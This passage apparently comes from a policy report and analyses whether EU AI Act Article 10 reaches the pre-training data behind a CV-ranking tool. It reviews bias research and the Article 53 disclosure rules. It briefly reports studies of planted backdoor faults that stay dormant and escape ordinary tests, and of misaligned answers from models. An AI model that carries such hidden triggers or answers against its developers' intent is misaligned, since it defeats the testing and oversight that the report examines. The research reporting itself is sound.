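### Who can look at the data

Premise 4 is true in the typical case, where the software company has only API access. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2023 that many of the most prominent developers did not document how they selected their data, and that others named their procedures but rarely justified them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a broader information gap between model providers, system providers and deployers, which they expect agents to widen.

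One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the models, and the software company could choose to build on one of those. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) identified 1,590 questions on which a version of OLMo 3 kept giving the same answer although many answers were possible. They searched its published fine-tuning data, about two million examples, for the source of each repeated answer and found a clear source for only a small fraction of them.

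That result is discouraging because fine-tuning data are tiny compared with pre-training data. If researchers can't trace most habits to a source in the small set, a software company with thirty employees has little hope of doing so in the large one. Access to the data does help with broader patterns. Using only a sample of the corpus, Yahia and colleagues found that word associations in the text correlated with the model's stereotypes. A company with access could do something similar for words such as "driver" and "older". It would learn something useful about tendencies, but not whether the data satisfy Article 10.

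### Inherited flaws: experiments from 2022 and 2023

The main objection to premise 5 is that fine-tuning corrects any flaws a model has from earlier training. People usually cite two older studies to support this view, but the findings of both are more complicated.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's representations of words, weakened its stereotypes with a debiasing method, or replaced it with a model that had no pre-training.

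Little of this affected the finished classifiers. However strongly the researchers debiased the model beforehand, it was still 1.3 times as likely to correctly recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The fine-tuning data statistically explained most of the disparities. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct guesses for "she" biographies to those for "he" biographies was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pre-trained model's stereotypes was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

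Steed and colleagues recommend that the software company concentrate on its own data, but their attempts to fix the fine-tuning data by simple means also failed. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation left the pattern of errors almost unchanged. When they deleted every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the comments used for fine-tuning, the pre-trained model still made nearly the same errors about the same groups (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), whereas for a model without pre-training the pattern disappeared (0.09). The pre-trained model flagged the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect the model learned this from the way people use the word on the web.

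Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, had more success with image models. They built a model with a strong gender bias by training it to tell men from women. They then fine-tuned it, along with less biased models, to recognise 11 features in photographs of faces, using 1,024 images for each feature. Starting from the biased model gave more biased results for 4 of the 11 features. The difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning images: about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

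They also tested whether a company with few images could correct an inherited bias by changing their mix. In one test, 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women, and the model wrongly "saw" eye bags much more often on men. Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among the positive examples in the fine-tuning images and left the test images as they were:

| Women among fine-tuning images with eye bags | Accuracy measure (1 is perfect) | Gap in false alarms between men and women |
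|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test images | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can cheaply correct inherited flaws, but it fits awkwardly with Article 10, because the best fine-tuning data did not match the population on which the researchers tested the model. A provider that made its fine-tuning data as representative as possible would have kept the 46-point gap. The rule on combinations could allow the skewed set, since it might count as part of a balanced whole. But the right amount of skew depends on what the pre-trained model has already learned, and a company that can't see the pre-training data can find that amount only by trial and error.

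Both studies concern classifiers with a narrow task. Wang and Russakovsky used one type of image model, retrained all its parameters, and note that other biases, such as stereotypes, may behave differently. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other tasks or other kinds of bias. A current language model that writes a score and a reason for each CV is very different from the classifiers in either study.

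Longpre and colleagues studied a more ordinary flaw, the age of the data. They pre-trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each one on news, Twitter and science tasks from particular years and tested it on each year separately. Performance fell as the gap between the pre-training text and the test year grew, even when the fine-tuning data came from the test year. This held in both directions, so the model with the newest text did worse on older material.

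The effect was small, roughly a seventh of the loss from a similar mismatch in the fine-tuning data. It was weak or absent in a much smaller model, so it may grow with model size, but extrapolating from 1.5 billion parameters to today's models would be unreliable. For the CV tool, this suggests that recent applications may not fully make up for a model whose training text predates a new qualification or job title. The company could partly work around this by adding the missing facts to its prompts.

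### What research since 2025 has found

Newer work on language models has mostly tried to separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as choosing differently when the same option is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

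The resulting models resembled each other more if they shared a pre-trained model than if they shared fine-tuning data. Grouping them by pre-trained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means the models don't fall into groups and 1 means they do so perfectly. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Even 0.104 is weak, though, and OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't show that the pre-training *data* made the difference.

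*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a cleaner test of the data. Researchers varied how much text portraying well-behaved AI systems went into pre-training, then gave all the models identical further training. The model with extra text of this kind gave misaligned answers, meaning answers its developers would not want, in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model with unfiltered text. Later training improved both but didn't close the gap. Oddly, a model with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the baselines. This resembles the finding on toxic text and is another reason to doubt that anyone can tell good pre-training data from bad just by reading it.

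Later training tends to change the overall level of social stereotyping in a model but not the relative order of groups. Yahia and colleagues compared models from three families before and after instruction training. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. In all three, stereotypes about gender remained the strongest, followed by profession and race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds that instruction training generally raised the models' expertise scores but changed the ranking of demographic groups little.

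In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak studied the gender that models assume when none is stated. After the full course of later training, the odds that a model assumed a woman were about three times as high as before across occupations, but stereotypes about which occupations are more typical of women persisted. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), instruction training partly reduced gender bias, but the models' biases before and after it had a correlation above 0.98. Prompting, the main way the CV tool adapts its model, also left the pattern of bias nearly intact.

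Studies of hiring are the hardest evidence to reconcile with premise 5 and the closest to the CV tool. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models fresh from pre-training showed only small differences between demographic groups. After instruction training, the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates much more strongly, so much of the bias was not inherited from pre-training.

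*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that some biases shrank after later training and others grew. Before later training, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, and IBM's Granite 4 was 6.5% less likely. Afterwards the gaps were −0.2% and +1.0%, nearly a complete correction. But Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 favoured women by 3.3% before later training and by 9.8% after it, and later training was consistently associated with more bias against applicants over 40. The software company that worried about its 400 older applicants could therefore find that its model provider had made the problem worse.

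Premise 5 therefore needs amending, because blaming pre-training data is too simple when the model provider's own fine-tuning can remove, add or hide flaws. But this changes little for the software company, since it can't inspect the provider's fine-tuning data either, and nobody compared that data with the job of ranking applicants in Germany and Austria.

The amendment matters more to anyone who wants to fix the problem. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, but their results show that this would be hard. They compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of documents raised the stereotype score on one test by 3.7 points with one corpus and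 lowered it by 1.85 points with another.

Chance adds to the difficulty. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, the overall scores were close together, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points. If a developer trains one model with a new filter and sees an improvement for one group, that improvement may be due to chance. All these models had at most 13 billion parameters, and two sets of sentence pairs are a narrow basis for conclusions about bias. The much larger commercial models may respond to data selection more predictably, but the published evidence doesn't show it.

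### Flaws that tests miss

The second half of premise 5, that tests can miss inherited flaws, has better support. The clearest case is planted faults, which an attacker can design to stay dormant in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can therefore fail to detect them. Further training on clean text weakened the faults somewhat in their experiments, but the company doing this training would have no way of knowing whether the model had contained any.

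Ordinary biases can also depend on how a tester asks. Vo and colleagues gave models 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. If a model gave the same answer in more than about two thirds of cases, they asked again in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called such a habit deep if it survived the rewording and shallow if it didn't. Across four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about three quarters of the habits were shallow.

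They then followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through its training:

| Stage of training | Deep habits (share of requests) | Shallow habits (share of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After first fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep habits were present before fine-tuning, which mainly added shallow ones. After fine-tuning, the deepest habits matched the pre-trained model's favourite answer 62% of the time, against 21% for the shallowest. Deep habits also seemed harder to remove, since more fine-tuning cut them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. That comparison is limited because there were fewer deep habits to begin with, and a preference for certain butterflies is not discrimination. But testing for bias raises the same problem. A company that tries one wording of its prompt will find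 many biases that disappear with the next wording, and it can't tell which ones will last.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which instruction-trained models showed less open prejudice but still had implicit bias. In one case, models showed little racial prejudice when the text named a person's race, but a great deal when the person wrote in African American English. The effect was particularly strong in models trained on human feedback. Such training may teach a model to respond carefully to the word "Black" without changing how it responds to subtler signals.

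This affects how far the argument's conclusion holds. Nobody compares the pre-training data with the CV tool's purpose, but the software company does judge the data's effects whenever it tests the product, at least for the cases it thinks of. Suppose it changes only the date of birth on a set of CVs and the scores stay the same. That would be reassuring but might be misleading, because many applicants leave out their date of birth, and a CV that begins with an apprenticeship in 1985 still reveals the applicant's approximate age.

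## Whether Article 10 covers the pre-training data of a model inside a high-risk system

From 2 December 2027, the software company with the CV tool must be able to show that its data meet Article 10. It holds its own data, so it can at least try to do this. The article's wording can be read in more than one way on which data sets it covers, so it is unclear whether the company must also answer for the text that another company used to pre-train the model.

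Under what can be called the whole-model reading, Article 10 covers every data set used to fit the model's parameters, including the pre-training data. Under the control reading, it covers only data that the system's provider chose or controls. Under the testing-only reading, a provider that does no training itself is responsible only for the data it uses to test the product.

### All the data that shaped the model

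The whole-model reading rests on the definition of training data in Article 3(29). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives it as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Pre-training fits the model's parameters, and the CV tool has no other learnable parameters. Article 10(1) then applies the quality criteria to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", whoever did the training. Product law supports this reading too, because a manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it buys.

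One objection is that the definition refers to training an AI system, whereas pre-training produces a model before any system exists. Taken literally, this objection would also exclude fine-tuning, which changes the model and not the software around it. A more careful version would count only training done while developing the system. That is possible, but it leads to the control reading and needs support from elsewhere in the Act.

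The larger problem is that the software company would have to show that the pre-training data, perhaps in combination with its own CVs, are relevant and sufficiently representative for ranking office applicants in Germany and Austria. Its best efforts would not excuse unrepresentative data, and with API access it can't see the data. Even when a model's training data are published, there is no accepted way to judge whether a trillion words are relevant and representative for one task. A recital lets providers rely on third parties that certify data governance, but a certifier would face the same difficulty.

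Under a strict reading of Article 10, almost no one who builds a high-risk product on another company's model could comply. A model provider selling its own recruitment tool would do slightly better, since it can check its own records. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this result. Article 25(4) requires companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give, so that the system's provider can "fully comply". That rule would make little sense if compliance were impossible.

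A milder version is to accept information from the supplier as evidence. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, comes close to this in its section 4.2. It proposes that suppliers who provide or integrate data tell the system's provider about:

- the type and general content of the data
- any quality checks, improvements or bias corrections
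- how they managed the data at each stage
- where available, quality metrics, records of composition, known gaps and the results of bias assessments

A supplier that has trained a model would give this information for the training, validation and testing data. Schnurr offers the list as a starting point for discussion and doesn't argue that a model's pre-training data fall under Article 10. But the list would have little purpose if a supplier's training data had no bearing on the provider's compliance. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, which makes it more notable that the paper didn't take a narrower view.

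With this information, the software company could show that someone had checked the data with reasonable care, but not that the data suit office jobs in Austria. An authority that accepted the list as sufficient would in effect be testing the supplier's diligence instead of the data's fitness for the purpose.

### Data the provider chose or controls

Paul and Nandy (2026) give the clearest statement of the control reading in *Governance-as-Code*, a workshop paper on automating compliance checks. They say a company that builds on someone else's model normally does not have to document the model's training corpus. It has to document the layers it controls, which they list as fine-tuning data, alignment data (examples that teach a model to behave as intended) and the documents the system retrieves. For the model itself, the company relies on the summary of training content that the model provider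 must publish. Their software checks only that this summary exists and that a computer can read it.

Paul and Nandy are right that the Act does not require a record of every item in a web-scale corpus. They present this as a correction of a common mistake, which they had made themselves in an earlier version. Technical writers had assumed that the Act required such a record and complained that nobody could produce one. However, Article 10 covers the quality of data as well as their documentation, so a company could be free from describing each document and still be responsible for whether the documents as a whole are suitable.

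Other provisions support the control reading better. Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for operations on data performed "before and for the purpose of" placing a high-risk system on the market. A developer that collects web pages for a general-purpose model isn't doing it for that purpose. Annex IV, which lists the required technical documentation, requires the provider to describe any use of pre-trained systems from third parties and how it integrated or modified them. This treats a pre-trained model more like a component from a supplier than a data set. A company can also carry out many of the practices in Article 10(2), such as labelling and cleaning, only on data it handles or commissions.

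The strongest textual argument against this reading is that other provisions of the Act limit duties to what a party controls, while Article 10 does not. Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure the quality of input data only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. Providers must keep a system's automatic logs only where the logs are under their control. A court could treat the omission from Article 10 as deliberate, though the Commission drafted the article in 2021 for a law that didn't yet mention general-purpose models.

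The company could meet its duties under the control reading. It would have to show that its rated applications, and the CVs it uses for validation and testing, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the jobs it names. It might also have to explain why it chose this model, since Article 10(2)(a) covers "relevant design choices". It would have a good answer if it had compared two models and chosen the one with better-documented data.

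The drawback of the control reading is that nobody checks the pre-training data against the tool's purpose, which is the gap described in the previous section. This reading can also be stricter than the whole-model reading. Suppose the company corrects a bias against older applicants by fine-tuning on a set in which half the successful applicants are over 55. That set could pass as part of a balanced combination only if the pre-training data count too. Judged alone, it looks unrepresentative of office applicants, and the company would have to defend it as a measure against bias under Article 10(2)(g).

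### Testing data only

The testing-only reading relies on the exception in Article 10(6) for systems developed without training techniques. A company that only writes prompts could argue that its development involved no training because it bought access to a finished model, much as it might have bought access to a database of job titles.

Schnurr doesn't discuss this argument, and Paul and Nandy expect the company to do more than the argument would require. Paragraph 6 gives it some support by referring to how a system is developed. But paragraph 1 refers to systems that use training techniques, and every answer a language model gives depends on its training.

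The results would also be odd. A firm that trained a small scoring model on its own 10,000 CVs would have to justify the quality of all of them, while a competitor that sent the same applications to a model trained on unknown text would have to justify only its test set. The firm that knew less about its data would have fewer duties, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about data governance.

Under this reading, the software company could easily comply. It would need test CVs that fit office jobs in Germany and Austria, with enough older applicants to measure errors reliably. The other high-risk requirements would still apply, so it would also have to test the tool against predefined metrics and thresholds and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Bias in the model would matter only as far as those tests revealed it.

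### Four ways of building the tool

The readings give different results depending on how the company builds its product:

| How the company builds the tool | Whole-model reading | Control reading | Testing-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | All the model's training data, plus the CVs for comparing prompts and for testing | The CVs for comparing prompts and for testing | The CVs for testing |
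| Light fine-tuning | The same, plus the company's rated applications | The rated applications, plus the CVs for comparing versions and for testing | Not available, because the company trains a model |
| Retrieving documents | As for prompting | As for prompting, and perhaps the documents the company supplies | The CVs for testing |
| An agent that gathers data | As for prompting | As for prompting | The CVs for testing |

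If the company only writes prompts, the control and testing-only readings differ very little. They could differ if it tries twenty wordings on a set of old applications and keeps the best one. The Act defines validation data partly as data for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters", and the wording of a prompt arguably fits that description. If it does, the old applications would have to meet the quality criteria under the control reading but not under the testing-only reading. If the company puts five rated applications into the prompt as worked examples, they affect the model's output much as fine-tuning examples would, but they aren't training data because they don't change the model's parameters.

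Light fine-tuning makes the boundary look arbitrary. If the company fine-tunes the model on 200 rated applications, it has clearly used training techniques and can no longer rely on the exception in paragraph 6. On the testing-only reading, it could still use the exception if it put the same 200 applications into a long prompt instead. The law would then discourage fine-tuning even where it is the best way to correct an inherited bias, as it was in the experiments with image models.

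### Retrieved documents

An employer's job description that the tool retrieves is input data, which Article 3(33) defines as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. The text isn't used to fit any parameters. Article 10 sets criteria for training, validation and testing data and doesn't mention input data. Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it doesn't require them to be complete or free of errors.

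This works if the employer supplies the documents. But the software company might also maintain a collection that all its customers share, such as descriptions of German and Austrian qualifications. The employer has no control over that collection, and on the strict wording Article 10 doesn't cover it either. The company would have only indirect duties, for instance to make the tool accurate and to include data management in its quality procedures. If half the descriptions of Austrian apprenticeships were out of date, an authority would have to object to the tool's results or the company's procedures rather than to the descriptions themselves.

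Paul and Nandy would close this gap by counting the retrieved documents among the data the company must document. They argue that such a collection changes daily and, because of its effect on the system's behaviour, is part of its "effective training data". This is sensible as engineering, but it stretches the definition of training data a long way. They illustrate the danger with an imagined credit advice chatbot whose document index the company rebuilds three weeks after the conformity assessment. The share of fabricated answers to specialist questions rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody reassesses the chatbot because the model's parameters haven't changed.

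They propose storing a digital fingerprint of the collection at the time of assessment, logging which passages the system used for each request, and reassessing the system when the collection changes. These are 3 of the 43 kinds of check in a framework that, on two companies' systems, found everything a manual expert audit found, with about 75% less labour. This is good evidence that a company could do such checks at reasonable cost, but it doesn't show whether Article 10 requires them.

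They may also be too pessimistic about the chatbot. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. The definition doesn't mention parameters, so a rebuild that more than doubles the error rate could well qualify, unless the provider planned for such rebuilds in its first assessment.

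### Data that an agent gathers

Suppose the company turns its tool into an agent that looks up applicants' former employers and professional profiles on the web. The information it finds is input data too, since the system acquires it directly. This information doesn't exist as a data set when the company carries out its conformity assessment, so the company has nothing to compare with the intended purpose. The employer is responsible for the information only to the extent that it controls it, which may be hardly at all if the agent picks its own sources. Schnurr points out that whoever runs a web service may not know that it is supplying data to a high-risk system, and that a written agreement seems infeasible for a connection that arises only while the system is running.

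This is a serious gap, because a single wrong profile, perhaps of someone with the same name, could decide an applicant's score. The company could restrict the agent to a list of approved sources. But on a broad version of the control reading, that might make the company responsible for the sources' quality, while a competitor whose agent searches freely would be responsible for less. The duty to manage foreseeable risks should discourage companies from allowing free searches to avoid responsibility, but it sets no standard for the data.

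If the company later trains the model on what the agent has collected, or on the agent's own past rankings, that material becomes training data, and the company must meet the quality criteria under both the whole-model and the control readings. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

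### What the Commission has said so far

No court or authority has decided which reading is correct. The high-risk rules don't yet apply, so no one has enforced Article 10. The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including those on data, and on responsibilities along the value chain. It sets no deadline for these, but the Omnibus added a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on overlaps with product law.

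Bertuzzi (2025) reported in September 2025, in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, that the AI Office planned to separate its guidance on which systems are high-risk from its guidance on how the obligations apply. The Commission produced a draft of the classification part in May 2026. This draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), promises further guidelines on the requirements "in the future", but there was no sign of them by early December 2026. The further guidelines won't be binding, and the draft notes that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

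The standard on data sets could settle the matter in practice, but a harmonised standard that covered only a provider's own data would give no presumption of conformity for pre-training data. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", technical rules with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard, if the standards bodies miss their deadlines and no standard is likely within a reasonable time.

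The control reading seems most likely to prevail, because it is the only one that small companies can satisfy and that does not turn paragraph 6 into an exemption for the largest models. A cautious company could comply with it and also ask its model provider for the information on Schnurr's list, recording what the provider refused to supply. This would cost little compared with a fine, which Paul and Nandy put at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

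Because providers of recruitment tools carry out their own conformity assessment, the software company must choose a reading of Article 10 before any authority does. If it chooses the control reading, the German authority could accept its file while the Austrian authority could ask for the pre-training data.

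## What model providers must document and disclose about their data

If the Austrian authority asks about the pre-training data, the software company can pass on only what its model provider has told it. Article 53 of the Act sets the minimum. It requires model providers to write three documents that deal with training data:

- technical documentation, which they must show the AI Office if it asks
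- information for downstream providers, such as the software company
- a summary of the training content, which they must publish

In all three, the provider describes its data or what it did with them, but doesn't have to show that the data are good enough for any purpose. A provider could train on badly skewed text, describe that text accurately in every document and still comply with Article 53.

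### Technical documentation for the AI Office

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must state the type, provenance, scope and main characteristics of the data, and the number of data points. It must also explain how it obtained, selected and curated the data, including any cleaning or filtering. It must describe its measures to detect unsuitable data sources and its methods to detect identifiable biases.

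The items on unsuitable data sources and bias are the most similar to Article 10's requirements. But Annex XI requires them only "where applicable", and the level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk, so a provider that has never checked for bias can probably comply by stating that it hasn't.

The Omnibus removed one reason model providers could give for not checking their models for bias. The new Article 4a lets them process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. The European Union added that this "does not create any obligation" to do so. Age is not one of the sensitive categories, so providers never needed this permission to check how their models treat older applicants.

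### Information for downstream providers

The software company, which has to answer for the CV tool, is entitled to a shorter document than the regulator. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the document must contain "at least" the items listed there. The item on data, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers only "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". It leaves out unsuitable sources, bias, the amount and scope of the data, and how the provider selected the data.

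Trade secrets are the likely reason. Data selection is among the things model providers guard most closely, and one office in Brussels is easier to hold to confidentiality than thousands of customers. Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding the details of selection, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a sentence on whether the provider checked for bias against older people.

Annex XII sets only a minimum, however. Article 53 also requires model providers to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties under the Act. The software company could argue that it can't comply with Article 10 without knowing more about the training data.

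Whether that argument works depends on which reading of Article 10 is correct. Under the whole-model reading, the company is responsible for the pre-training data and clearly needs the information. Under the control reading, the model provider could reply that the company's duties don't extend to those data. The company would then have to argue that it needs to understand the model's limitations, which supports a request for test results better than a request for a description of the data.

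### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice puts these duties into a practical form. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, introduce its Transparency chapter, which combines the two annexes in a single Model Documentation Form. Tick boxes beside each field show who may receive the information. The fields on data divide as follows:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
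|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data (text, images and so on) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Scope and main characteristics, such as subject, region and language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
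| Measures to detect bias | Yes | Yes | No |

The form's recommended lengths for the five fields that call for a written description add up to 1,400 words. Of these, the downstream provider receives only the 300 on curation. The provenance field is a set of checkboxes with labels such as "web crawling", "user data" and "publicly available datasets". Nearly every developer of a large language model could tick the box for web crawling, so the software company would learn very little from it.

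The form also has a field for the model's intended uses, the closest thing in the model rules to an intended purpose. Its examples are broad, such as "translation" and "productivity enhancement". A provider can instead list only the uses it restricts or prohibits. All three recipients get this field, so the software company can at least find out whether its provider restricts or prohibits use in recruitment tools.

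In the field on unsuitable sources, the provider describes how it detects sources that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses". This wording resembles the test in Article 10, but the examples that follow are all defects whatever the use: illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent, and personal data that the provider may not lawfully process. A provider that lists only measures against these has probably filled in the field correctly, without addressing whether its data suit any particular use.

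### Requests, deadlines and confidentiality

Companies that sign the Transparency chapter must give downstream providers their part of the form without waiting for a request. They must also publish contact details for further questions and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or to comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at the latest unless circumstances are exceptional. The Act sets no such deadline, so the 14 days apply only to signatories.

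The software company might ask its provider how much of the training text is in German, what the provider did about bias against older people, and how the model scores identical CVs with different dates of birth. The form reserves the first two answers for the authorities. The provider might reply with a link to its public summary, call its bias measures confidential, and suggest that the company run the CV test itself. The company would receive this reply within 14 days but learn little from it.

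The signatory can refuse in this way because its duty to answer doesn't override intellectual property or trade secrets. The Code has no procedure for deciding whether a refusal is justified. Under Article 89 of the Act, a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office, but a small company may hesitate to do so if its only product runs on the supplier's model.

Authorities also receive information only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task. A national authority goes through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model. If the authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office has 30 days under Article 75(3) to supply what it considers relevant.

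The German authority could therefore read about the model's bias measures, but the software company could not. Everyone who receives the form must keep its contents confidential. So if the authority found that the model provider had done nothing about age bias, it could order the software company to fix the CV tool but might have trouble explaining why it was suspicious.

### The public summary of training content

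The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the compulsory format of the published summary. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, such as authors who suspect that a developer has copied their books. The Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the training data are and to act against discrimination where necessary.

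The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to later fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover documents that a system retrieves while running, unless the model learns from them. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Only whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
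| Other private data sets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), period, type of content and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content |
| Data from the provider's users | Whether it used them, and from which services |
| Text or images generated by AI | Whether it used them, and which models produced them |

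A public data set counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used for training, so a provider never has to name more than 33 text data sets. Small and medium-sized providers need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The template's size ranges are very wide. For text, a provider chooses among less than 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. One corpus in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of another. The provider also doesn't have to publish the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

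Even so, the software company should start with the summary, which could give it information that Annex XII does not. The provider must describe the languages in its data, where applicable, particularly the EU's official languages. It should also describe national, regional or demographic features where relevant, readily available and practicable. The list of domains might show whether the provider collected text from German job sites, though not how much. Under the template, providers publish online much the same information about language and region that the form reserves for the authorities.

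According to the European Commission, a provider that trains a published model on additional data must update the summary every six months if the new data change its content, or sooner if the change is significant. The CV tool might switch to a new model version between updates, so the company needs to check which versions a summary covers.

### Comparison with Article 10

The table compares Article 10 with the three documents. "Description" means the provider must say what it has or what it did. "Duty to act" means it must do the work, and "quality standard" means the data themselves must be good enough.

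| Aspect of the data | Article 10 | Annex XI (AI Office) | Annex XII (downstream providers) | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Duty to act | Description | Description | Description |
| Curation | Duty to act | Description | Description | Description, but only of copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Representativeness | Quality standard | Description of scope and main characteristics | Nothing | Description of languages and, where practicable, of regions and population groups |
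| Errors | Quality standard | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Bias examination | Duty to act | Description of methods, where applicable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data gaps | Duty to act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The annexes address data errors only through curation, since a provider describing its curation would presumably mention how it cleaned its data. They don't address data gaps at all, because the model provider has no particular use in mind.

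Descriptions can still be useful. If a summary shows that 95% of the text is in English, the software company knows that it should test the tool thoroughly on German CVs. A model provider that has to describe its bias checks to a regulator also has some reason to carry them out. But when the company writes its Article 10 file, it can't cite the model provider's documentation as proof that the pre-training data meet a standard, because the model provider never had to assess them against one.

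### Open-source and older models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some free and open-source models from the requirements to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream providers. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, and exempt providers must still provide the public summary.

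A software company that builds its CV tool on an exempt model can run the model on its own servers and fine-tune it as it likes, but Article 53 doesn't entitle it to the Annex XII document or to extra information. The company may have only the public summary and whatever else the developer chooses to release. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which is far more than the law requires, but most developers of open models don't disclose that much.

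Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't find information for the summary despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they may leave it out if they state and justify the omission. The deadline falls four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment. The software company should therefore have documentation for any non-exempt model it uses in time for its conformity assessment, though an older model's public summary may have gaps.

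### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it hasn't committed to the documentation form or the 14-day deadline. Meta refused to sign. As of January 2026, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

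Article 53 also binds non-signatories, but they must demonstrate their compliance to the AI Office in some other way. The software company's choice of model therefore affects how quickly it can expect answers.

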